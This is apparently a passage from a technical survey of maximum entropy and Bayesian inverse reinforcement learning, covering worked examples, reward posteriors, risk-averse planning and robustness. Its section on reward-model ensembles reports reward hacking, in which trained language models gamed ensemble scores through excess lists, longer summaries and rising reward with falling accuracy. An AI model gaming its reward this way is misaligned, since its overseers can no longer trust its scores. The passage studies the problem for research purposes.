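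Computing the prediction is harder on a real map because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Twenty junctions with two exits each give about a million paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by making one backward pass through the network from the destination and then one forward pass from the start.

Suppose the toll driver first chooses between the free road and the toll road. After the first toll, the driver can leave the toll road or stay on it and pay again. Each toll multiplies a path's weight by 0.178.

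1. **Backward pass.** Start with a weight of 1 at the destination. At the second junction, leaving has weight 1 and staying has weight 0.178, for a total of 1.178. At the start, the free road has weight 1 and the toll road has weight 0.178 × 1.178, or 0.210, for a total of 1.210.
2. **Action probabilities.** Divide each option's weight by the total at its junction. The driver takes the toll road with probability 0.210/1.210, or 0.174, and then stays on it with probability 0.178/1.178, or 0.151.
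3. **Forward pass.** Multiply the probabilities from the start onwards. The driver pays the first toll with probability 0.174 and the second with probability 0.174 × 0.151, or 0.026. Their sum is the expected number of tolls, 0.2.

The total at the start, 1.210, is Z, so the backward pass has summed the weights of all the paths without listing them. Its running time grows with the number of road segments and the length of the trips, rather than with the number of paths.

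Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the published version of the passes can miscalculate the expected features when actions have random outcomes, which the original authors confirmed to them. On a small grid representing slippery ice, an exact algorithm learned a reward with less than a tenth of the error of the 2008 version, and the log-likelihood of the demonstrations was −133 instead of −336.

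Snoswell and colleagues also restate the method in terms of KL divergence. Let q be a reference distribution over paths. Minimising D(P‖q) while matching the feature averages gives

P(ζ) = q(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z.

In ordinary maximum entropy IRL, q includes only the environment's randomness. Relative entropy IRL, a related method, also includes a baseline policy in q. It has the same mathematical form as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so here too, any route the baseline policy never takes keeps zero probability.

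### Whole paths and single decisions

Ziebart and colleagues use a map with three paths from A to B, all with the same reward, to show how their model differs from one that makes a noisy choice at each junction. At the first junction, one exit leads straight along path 3, and the other leads to a second junction where paths 1 and 2 divide.

In an action-level model, the driver chooses noisily at each junction according to the best reward still available. Both exits are equally good by that measure, so path 3 gets 50 per cent and paths 1 and 2 get 25 per cent each. The maximum entropy model gives each path one third. On the return trip from B to A, the junctions come in a different order, which changes the action-level probabilities but not the maximum entropy ones.

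The backward pass produces the equal shares. Two paths lead on from the second junction, so its total weight is twice that of a single path, and the exit leading to it from the first junction gets two thirds of the probability. In the action-level model, each option competes only with the others at the same junction, so a path through many junctions with many exits loses probability at each one, and the best path may not be the most probable.

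The difference also affects the inferred reward. If the driver takes each path equally often, a learner that assumes action-level choice has to infer an extra penalty on path 3 to explain why it is not more popular. But if drivers decide at each junction, the path-level model makes the opposite mistake. Which model is better depends on how people choose, and only comparing predictions with data can settle that.

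### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues made this comparison with satellite positioning data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. The road network had over 300,000 segments. Each path had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns.

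Every model received the start and destination of each test trip and had to predict the route.

| Model | Average share of route distance matched | Trips with at least 90 per cent matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | None |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | None |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
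| Cheapest route under the weights learned from noisy choice | 77.74% | 50.75% | None |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The differences are statistically significant, but the gain in matched distance over the best action-level result is only about one percentage point. The gap in log probability is more relevant to how a model treats alternatives. Assuming natural logarithms, the maximum entropy model gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability, as a geometric average. The paper's text refers to these routes as training trips, but the caption of its results table refers to them as withheld trips. If they were training trips, the log probabilities are weaker evidence of how well the models generalise.

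Ziebart and colleagues also restricted the model to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, to save computing time and limit paths that go round in circles. Paths outside that class had a probability of exactly zero, like the two-toll route in the last row of the earlier table. The study is therefore evidence for spreading probability over sensible alternatives, but it provides little evidence about spreading it over all possible paths.

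A later test suggests that the details of the algorithm matter. Snoswell and colleagues fitted maximum entropy models to 13,551 taxi trips in Porto and tested them on another 5,808. Their exact algorithm predicted routes best, but the 2008 algorithm did much worse than choosing the shortest route. The Pittsburgh study's restriction to reasonable paths may explain part of this difference, since it kept long detours from taking up probability.

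Because the model gives a probability to every allowed path, it can also estimate where a driver is going. By Bayes' rule, a destination becomes less likely when the route so far is an inefficient way to reach it. In one of the Pittsburgh examples, a taxi heading west probably has a western destination, but eastern destinations remain possible, and their probability can rise again if the taxi turns round.

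### Random outcomes and causal entropy

The path formula goes wrong when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a driver can take a ring road and always lose 2 points, or take a bridge and lose nothing if it is clear but 4 points if it is jammed. The bridge is jammed half the time, and the driver finds out only on arrival. Both options have the same expected loss.

The 2008 approximation multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its random events. The bridge gets a weight of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × exp(−4), or 0.509, and the ring road gets exp(−2), or 0.135. The model therefore predicts that the driver takes the bridge 79 per cent of the time and finds it clear on 98 per cent of those trips, as if the driver could choose the traffic. If the driver actually uses both roads equally, a learner with this model could infer that the driver dislikes the bridge by an extra 1.3 points.

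Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of the whole path is the sum of the entropy of the environment's random events and the causal entropy, which is the entropy of the driver's decisions, each conditioned on what the driver knows at the time. Maximising this sum rewards actions with uncertain outcomes, even when they are risky. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrects this by maximising only the causal entropy. The two methods agree when the environment has no random events, because its entropy is then zero.

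The solution has the form π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + E[V(s′)] and V(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)).

The expectation E averages over the random next state s′. For the bridge, the average value is −2, the same as for the ring road, so each has a probability of 50 per cent. Replacing the logarithm of the sum in V with an ordinary maximum would turn this procedure into the standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy. The worst-case log-loss guarantee also holds for a forecaster who knows how the environment behaves and predicts each action from the events so far.

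In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter. They generated five imperfect demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller because no cost function made the demonstrated behaviour optimal. The optimal controller for the costs learned by the causal entropy method outperformed the demonstrations under the true costs. But the noise was random, so the test favours a method that treats mistakes as random.

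The standard method is also limited by using the same entropy weight in every state. Changing it makes the policy more or less random everywhere at once, although a taxi driver may choose carefully in a busy centre and casually in a quiet suburb. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore learn a separate weight μ(s) for each state from its features, so that π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/μ(s)). They report better results than earlier algorithms on human and simulated demonstrations. But separate weights make choices harder to interpret, since an even split between two roads may mean that they are almost equally good or that μ is large at that junction.

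### Neural networks and adversarial training

The likelihood formula also works when a neural network computes the reward. The gradient is then the difference between how a change in the network's parameters affects the reward of demonstrated paths and how it affects the reward of the model's own paths. Gleave and Toyer note that the justification from matching averages no longer applies, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

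The main obstacle is Z, a sum over all possible paths, which cannot be computed exactly for tasks such as controlling a robot arm. Three well-known methods handle it differently, and each includes the entropy term.

- **Guided cost learning** estimates Z from sampled paths, dividing each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of sampling it. It trains the sampling policy to maximise reward plus entropy, so that the samples cover all the paths that contribute to Z.
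- **Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL)** trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and a policy to fool the classifier. The policy also receives a bonus of λ times its causal entropy. As Bui and colleagues explain, the method produces a policy without recovering a reward function.
- **Adversarial IRL (AIRL)** gives the classifier a special form, exp(r)/(exp(r) + π), where r is a learned reward score and π is the policy's probability for the action. The policy's training signal is then r − ln π, and the second term is an entropy bonus.

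AIRL, for example, protects rare actions with a bonus that grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero. An action with a probability of 2.6 per cent receives a bonus of 3.6, against 0.2 for an action with a probability of 83 per cent. But like any other reward, the bonus cannot protect an action that the policy never samples during training. In GAIL, the designer can set the entropy weight λ to zero, and then only the match with the demonstrations keeps the policy spread out.

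### Recent uses

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, use the maximum entropy model to infer a goal from a single demonstration. Their agent first practises reaching goals that it sets for itself, without demonstrations or rewards. When it then receives a demonstration τ, it estimates the probability of each goal g from

p(g|τ) ∝ p(g) exp(R_g(τ)) / Z_g,

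where R_g(τ) is the reward that the demonstration earns if g is the goal.

Z_g corrects for how easy the goal is to reach. Suppose 100 paths cross a town, 50 of them go through the main square, and one of those 50 also goes through a certain alley. Visiting the goal earns 3 points. The path through the alley earns the same reward whether the goal is the square or the alley, so a learner that ignores Z_g assigns the two goals equal probability. But Z_g is about 1,054 for the square and 119 for the alley, which makes the alley about nine times as likely to be the goal. Wantlin and colleagues prove that a similar earlier method, which leaves out this correction, can infer the wrong goal. Since Z_g is hard to compute, they train a neural network to approximate the probabilities directly, and they report better imitation than earlier methods on simulated control tasks.

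In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) use the model to learn which states are forbidden. Their data come from several experts with different preferences who obey the same rules. The algorithm groups the demonstrations, fits a reward to each group, and then rules out unvisited states one at a time as long as this raises the likelihood enough.

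Ruling out an unvisited state can only raise the likelihood, because it removes paths from Z without removing any demonstration. In the toll example, banning the two-toll route makes the ten recorded trips 30 per cent more probable, even with the penalty per toll unchanged. The only protection against false bans is therefore the minimum increase in likelihood required to add a ban. On a 6-by-6 grid with 20 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly ruled out the water tiles, but also several harmless tiles that neither type of expert had any reason to visit.

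Researchers have also applied IRL to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Adding a token has only one possible result, so path entropy and causal entropy are the same. The main practical difficulty is again computing Z. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so training has to compare the demonstrated answers with a small sample of the model's answers. Using this sample lets training correct mistakes in the model's own text, which never appear when training uses demonstrations alone. But answers that the model almost never produces have almost no effect on the estimate of Z, so their probabilities depend mainly on how the network generalises.

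## Keeping many reward functions in play

Maximum entropy IRL spreads probability over many paths, but it learns a single set of reward weights. Bayesian IRL instead gives every candidate reward function a probability and updates those probabilities as demonstrations arrive. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the method to deal with reward ambiguity, since several quite different reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations.

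If the demonstrations D consist of state-action pairs (s, a), Bayes' rule gives

P(R|D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ [exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b))].

P(R) is the prior, and the product is the noisy-choice probability of the recorded actions. Q\* is the value of an action under R if the expert acts perfectly afterwards.

Suppose a learner considers four possible rewards per toll, +1, 0, −1 and −2, and starts with a probability of 25 per cent on each. With β = 2, the driver's ten trips raise the probability of −1 to 94 per cent and leave 6 per cent on −2 and 0.4 per cent on 0. The probability of +1 falls to about 10⁻¹⁴, but enough later evidence could still raise it. To predict the next trip, the learner averages the predictions from all four rewards, weighted by these probabilities, which gives the two-toll route a probability of 1.6 per cent.

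The denominator in the formula differs between candidates, so it affects the result. Ramachandran and Amir absorb it into an overall constant, while later papers write it out. Without it, the ten trips would favour indifference over a penalty of one point per toll by 55 to 1, when the correct ratio is 260 to 1 in favour of the penalty.

The prior expresses what the designer knows in advance. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a designer who knows only the range of the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace prior if most states should matter little, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range if a few states are goals. For adventure games, in which a player collects treasure and avoids guards, they used a prior that links the rewards of states that differ in a single detail, such as whether a door is locked. This prior led to more accurate estimates of the true rewards than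 a uniform or Gaussian prior did.

### Sampling from the posterior

With more than a few states, no simple formula gives the posterior's average or spread. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Pick a random reward function from a grid of possible values and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposal. If not, improve it until it is, which usually takes only a few steps.
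4. Divide the proposal's posterior probability by that of the current reward function. Move to the proposal with a probability equal to this ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1.
5. Return to step 2, keeping the reward functions visited along the way as samples.

In the toll example, the algorithm always accepts a move from −2 to −1 but accepts the reverse move only 6 per cent of the time. In the long run it spends about sixteen times as long at −1 as at −2, which matches the posterior.

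Ramachandran and Amir prove that with N states and a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows only as N² if the rewards shrink in proportion to 1/N. They consider this assumption harmless because rescaling the rewards does not change the optimal policy. But with a fixed β, it also makes the expert noisier as N grows.

In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk recovered the rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm that returns a single reward function, and its policies lost less reward. One simulated expert in these tests had not quite finished learning, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

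PolicyWalk is slow because a proposal can require solving a planning problem. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by proposing Q-values and working backwards to the rewards:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′, b)].

The ValueWalk algorithm computes the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the resulting rewards, with a correction for the change of variables. The calculation also has a usable gradient, which lets the sampler make large moves that it is still likely to accept. The table shows the computing time per effective sample, which accounts for the similarity of successive samples.

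| States in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with gradients | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 seconds | 0.80 seconds | 0.20 seconds |
| 36 | 9.00 seconds | 4.18 seconds | 0.71 seconds |
| 144 | 246.43 seconds | 18.44 seconds | 0.77 seconds |

ValueWalk also handles continuous states. On three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, it approached the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, a faster method that keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values. When trained on few demonstrations of the landing task, AVRIL gave the expert's actions in new runs a typical probability of about 0.00005, even though only four actions were available. But ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with one to five minutes for AVRIL.

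*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with a neural network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, and the correlations between Q-values. Training raises the probability of the demonstrations and penalises the KL divergence from the learned reward distribution to the prior. The researchers tested this method, QVIRL, on 100 random 8-by-8 grids with five short demonstrations each. Its 90 per cent intervals contained a state's true reward 90 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for ValueWalk and 52 per cent for AVRIL.

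QVIRL can also learn from the raw pixels of Atari games. After 20 demonstrations of Pong, it scored 19.7 points, close to the 20.0 of IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns a single set of Q-values. Its log-likelihood on new expert actions was −2.1, against −12.4 for IQ-Learn. The results for Space Invaders were similar, with a slightly lower game score but a much better log-likelihood. In these games, keeping the uncertainty made the model much better at predicting the expert's actions but did not improve its play.

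### When the average reward is enough

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that if an agent's only goal is to maximise expected reward, it can replace the whole posterior with its mean without doing any worse.

The proof relies on the fact that the value of a fixed policy π is a weighted sum of the rewards, Σ d(s) R(s), where d(s) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to visit state s. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so

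E[value of π under R] = value of π under E[R].

The policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value. It also has the smallest expected loss compared with the best policy for the true reward, because the value of that policy does not depend on what the agent does. Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for several ways of combining the losses from different starting states, but the proof works only for a sum or an average. If the goal is to minimise the largest loss, another policy may do better.

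Suppose a delivery robot reaches a kind of terrain that appeared in none of its demonstrations. According to its posterior, crossing is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, while going round is worth 0. The mean value of crossing is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4, so a risk-neutral robot crosses. A robot certain that crossing is worth +0.4 would also cross.

The unlikely hypothesis still affects the mean. If the bad outcome were worth −10, the mean would be −0.1 and the robot would go round. A robot that kept only the most probable reward function would cross in both cases.

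The theorem also assumes that the robot learns nothing more before it decides. If it could ask someone about the terrain, it would cross when the answer was +1 and go round when the answer was −5, for an expected value of 0.9. The answer is therefore worth up to 0.5 points, even to a risk-neutral robot. The robot that was certain crossing was worth 0.4 would have no reason to ask.

### Planning for the worst cases

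An agent that cares about bad outcomes has a more direct use for the spread. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a method called BROIL, which chooses the policy that maximises

λ × (expected performance) + (1 − λ) × (average performance in the worst cases).

The second average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and the designer chooses what fraction of the posterior counts as the worst cases. Setting λ = 1 gives the policy for the posterior mean, while at λ = 0 the policy depends only on the worst cases.

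In the terrain example, the worst tenth of cases all score −5, so a robot that considers only those cases goes round. With a mixture of the two aims, crossing scores 0.4λ − 5(1 − λ), so the robot crosses only if λ is above 0.93. If the mixture uses the worst half of cases instead, which average −0.2, the robot crosses for any λ above one third.

Brown and colleagues solve the problem as a linear programme. With thousands of states, this takes a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

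In one of their tests, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Waiting costs little on average, but the risk of very high costs grows as a machine ages. The policy optimised for the mean reward never replaced the parts. The policy optimised for the worst 1 per cent of cases always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ produced policies with slightly lower expected reward but much smaller losses in the worst cases.

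In another test, the policy optimised for the worst cases behaved differently depending on how performance was defined. A single demonstration crossed white cells and avoided red ones, but it did not show what to do in a corner where the shortest way out led over red. The policy optimised for the mean reward took the shortest way. When Brown and colleagues measured performance by total reward, the policy optimised for the worst cases also crossed a red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the detour crossed more of them. When they measured performance relative to the demonstrator, who had visited only white cells, that policy avoided red cells.

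Risk aversion brought little benefit in the 100 random grids that Bajgar and colleagues used to test QVIRL. They scaled returns so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100, and judged every policy by ValueWalk's posterior. Planning for the worst tenth of cases with ValueWalk raised the average return in those cases from 59.9 to 62.1 but lowered the overall average from 112.1 to 107.7. With QVIRL's approximate posterior, the worst-tenth average rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, and the overall average fell from 106.4 to 89.6. Both gains are smaller than their standard errors. Planning for the worst cases relies on the tails of the posterior, which an approximation may reproduce less accurately than the mean.

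Sampling also reintroduces probabilities of exactly zero. Brown and colleagues represented the posterior by 2,000 samples, so any reward function outside that set had zero probability in planning. A hypothesis with a posterior probability of one in 10,000 would be missing from 82 per cent of such sets, and the planner would ignore it, however disastrous the plan would be if the hypothesis were true.

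### Situations that the designer never considered

The terrain example takes the robot's degree of uncertainty as given. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) derives this uncertainty from the conditions under which the designer wrote the reward function. In the paper's example, a designer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to encounter only dirt, grass and targets. After deployment, the robot encounters lava. The value her reward function gives lava is accidental.

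In inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's written reward as evidence about the reward she intended. The model assumes that she probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward|true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the resulting behaviour in training).

The training environment contained no lava, so the value of lava did not affect behaviour there. Rewards that penalise lava explain Alice's choice as well as rewards that ignore it, so the robot remains as uncertain about the value of lava as it was before observing her. It becomes less uncertain about the value of grass, because the training environment contained grass.

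Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average reward would discard this uncertainty, as the 2007 theorem implies. Their robot instead samples reward functions from the posterior and plans for the worst case among them. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. The task was harder when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

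Planning for the worst case also requires choosing which behaviour has value 0. In the terrain example, going round is worth 0 under both hypotheses. If the designer gives crossing the value 0 instead, going round is worth −1 with probability 0.9 and +5 with probability 0.1. The preferences under each hypothesis are the same, but the worst tenth of cases for going round now averages −1, which is less than the 0 for crossing, so the cautious robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points, and the most successful was the average behaviour in training, which makes the robot fall back on what is familiar.

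This caution applies to anything new, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expect the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

### Choosing which demonstrations to request

In active IRL, the learner chooses the situations in which the expert gives demonstrations. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows that a natural rule, requesting demonstrations wherever the expert's next action is hardest to predict, can prevent all learning. One of the paper's grids contains a "jail" that no action can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert chooses at random and its choices contain no information about the reward. Because those choices are also the hardest to predict, a learner following this rule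 requests demonstrations from the jail forever.

Their own rule, PAC-EIG, selects demonstrations that should reveal the most about the learner's mistakes. In each state, the learner compares its current choice with each alternative action and classifies the choice as at least as good, slightly worse or much worse. It then requests the demonstration expected to most reduce its uncertainty about these classifications. In the grid with the jail, this rule found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. A similar rule, which selects demonstrations for what they should reveal about the reward itself, did equally well.

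The aim is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its expected return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG reaches this standard after a finite number of demonstrations on average. This is because the learner's initial uncertainty is finite and, until a policy meets the standard, there is always a state where a demonstration yields at least a minimum amount of information.

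The bound is very loose. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to more than a trillion demonstrations. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid with two starting points, a version of the rule that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the standard within 50 queries, each about a single state. It beat the other rules on that grid, but on a smaller grid where the agent could start anywhere, an older rule based on the risk of large losses did about as well.

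Active learning needs a posterior with realistic uncertainty. When active learning was used to choose demonstrations in random grids, the results with QVIRL nearly matched those with ValueWalk. With AVRIL, whose intervals were much too narrow, learning stalled after ten queries.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. These networks are too large for the samplers described above. A common substitute is an ensemble of several reward models trained from different random starting points. The reward is uncertain where these models disagree.

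Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members shared the same pretraining (the initial training on general text) and differed only in the random seed for learning from preferences. In the other, each member also had its own pretraining. Preference data determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues first had to give the members a common zero point, which planning for the worst case also requires.

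They used the ensembles to pick the best of several candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with a summary from the original language model. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the picks won 85.3 per cent of the time for a single model, 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 per cent for one with separate pretraining. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as more cautious rules, such as subtracting the standard deviation.

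However, the ensembles did not prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to give answers that score highly without being good. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of a chat assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length. The reward models in the ensemble had made the same mistakes, so disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

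Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how shared errors limit an ensemble. If J members have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the ensemble's average error is

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

An average over J ensemble members with pairwise correlation ρ has the same variance as an average over J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. In one audit, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

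The remaining error matters more when scores are used to choose among answers. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the highest of K scores overstates that answer's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance above. This excludes any error shared by all answers to the prompt. With 32 answers and σ = 1, the limit is 2.6 for one member, 2.1 for the four correlated members and 1.3 for four independent ones.

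Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the members' scores alone. Suppose four members all give a long-winded answer 8 points. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5, with all four overrating it. The scores, and the disagreement between them, are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence about the answer's quality.

One study tested five reward models on school maths problems, with 32 candidate answers from a small language model for each problem. Using all five instead of one raised the share of problems with a correct pick by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. At least one candidate was correct for 37 per cent of the test problems, but the ensemble average picked a correct answer for only 10 per cent. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores did significantly better.

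Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which collecting labels where an ensemble disagreed worked no better than collecting them at random. Eisenstein and colleagues mention a possible reason: the ensemble's members shared the same pretraining.

Other methods try to represent uncertainty with less computation. Ensemble members can share most of a network and differ only in their output layers, or in small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which the adapters protected better against reward hacking. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes several Bayesian alternatives. One fits an approximate posterior to the adapter weights, which reduces over-optimisation when a system picks the best of several answers. Another uses an output layer that predicts a distribution of scores and separates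 noise in the labels from the model's own uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) includes reward uncertainty when training the language model itself.

These methods can still miss errors in answers that are far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that any uncertainty estimate may miss the same kinds of errors as an ensemble if it does not account for this distance.

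Two results support the distinction between independent and shared errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when a policy is trained on an ensemble of n members that are right on average, its true reward approaches the best achievable, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the members share a bias, training approaches the best policy for the biased reward instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which several language models together judged another model's answers to maths problems. Training was smoother than with a single judge, but the model's accuracy fell after an initial improvement while the reward kept rising.

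### When the prior leaves out the true reward

If all the reward functions in an ensemble share an error, none of them is right, even if they disagree with one another. The ensemble then resembles a prior that gives the true reward function zero probability.

Suppose the toll driver doesn't mind tolls and usually takes the free road because it passes a child's school. The learner considers only reward functions that assign a fixed reward to each toll. With β = 2 and a flat prior, it estimates a penalty of 0.86 points per toll from the ten trips, with a standard deviation of about 0.34. After 1,000 trips in the same proportions, the estimate is still 0.86 but the standard deviation falls to 0.03, so the learner is almost certain of a false explanation. If the city then suspends the tolls, the learner predicts that the driver will choose among the three routes at random, but the driver still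 usually takes the road past the school.

Risk-averse planning and active learning do not correct this mistake, because both rely on the posterior's spread, which is now very small. A learner that had kept even 1 per cent probability on "prefers the free road for some other reason" could recover after a few trips without tolls.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise do not expect inverse reward design to work well unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if their robot saw each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three colours would express what Alice wants. The set of candidate rewards can be larger than the set a designer can write. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the written reward is a weighted sum of chosen features, but allows the true reward to come from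 any set over which approximate Bayesian inference is feasible.

The favourable results for Bayesian IRL come mostly from simulations that avoid this problem. In the random grids used to test PAC-EIG, the true rewards came from the learner's own prior, and the learner knew β. The simulated experts in the QVIRL grids also followed the noisy-choice model. The accurate 90 per cent intervals therefore show that the computation works when the assumptions hold, but they are little evidence of how well it works for people whose aims or biases the model leaves out.

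Outside evidence can expose a missing hypothesis, but it has errors too. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models, from different model families, that they had kept out of the ensembles as independent checks. The two models ranked answers to maths problems somewhat similarly, with a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so an ensemble that looked accurate by one check could look inaccurate by the other.

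## Performance when rewards, dynamics or tasks change

A policy that can reach its goal in several ways should cope better when one of them stops working. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turned this intuition into theorems about reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which maximises

expected total reward + α × expected entropy of the policy's choices.

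The weight α corresponds to 1/β in the noisy-choice model, so a larger α makes behaviour more random. The reward can come from a designer or from maximum entropy IRL, so the theorems are also relevant to policies a robot derives from demonstrations.

### Protection against a changed reward

Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then replaces the reward r with a less favourable one, r̃. For a single decision with α = 1, the adversary can choose any r̃ that satisfies

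ln Σ_a exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε.

The budget ε limits how far the adversary can lower the rewards, so a larger cut to one action's reward leaves less to cut from the others. Eysenbach and Levine prove that a policy's worst expected reward within this budget equals its original expected reward plus its entropy, apart from a constant. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy therefore also has the best worst case.

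Their simplest example has two actions, worth 2 points and 1 point. The table shows the result for ε = 1.

| Policy | Expected reward if nothing changes | Worst expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Each action half the time | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| Maximum entropy policy (73 and 27 per cent) | 1.73 | 1.31 |

Against the first policy, the adversary cuts the reward for the first action to 1 point and compensates by raising the reward for the second, which the policy never takes. Against the maximum entropy policy, the adversary's best option is to make both actions worth 1.31 points. If the reward stays the same, the maximum entropy policy earns 0.27 points less than the first policy.

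The result depends on the adversary having to trade off one action against another. As α approaches zero, the permitted set grows until the adversary can lower every action's reward by ε at once, so mixing actions no longer helps.

### Protection against changed dynamics

The second theorem concerns changes in how actions affect the world. Let p be the probabilities of the next state during training and p̃ the adversary's version. The permitted changes satisfy

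average over runs of Σ_t ln ∬ [p(s′|s_t, a) / p̃(s′|s_t, a)] da ds′ ≤ ε.

The adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many, within a total limit ε. Eysenbach and Levine show that ε is at least the policy's total action entropy over a run, so a more random policy is robust to larger changes.

The guarantee requires positive rewards and a different training objective. To do well on r under changed dynamics, the designer has to apply the entropy bonus to a pessimistic reward,

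r̄ = (1/T) ln r(s, a) + entropy of the next state,

where T is the length of the run. The worst-case total reward is then at least T exp(J), where J is the reward-plus-entropy score computed with r̄ in the training environment. The logarithm makes very low rewards costly, and the last term favours states where the outcome is already uncertain. That term is a constant if every state is equally noisy, but otherwise the designer needs a good model of the environment to compute it. A policy trained in the usual way on r itself has no such guarantee for r.

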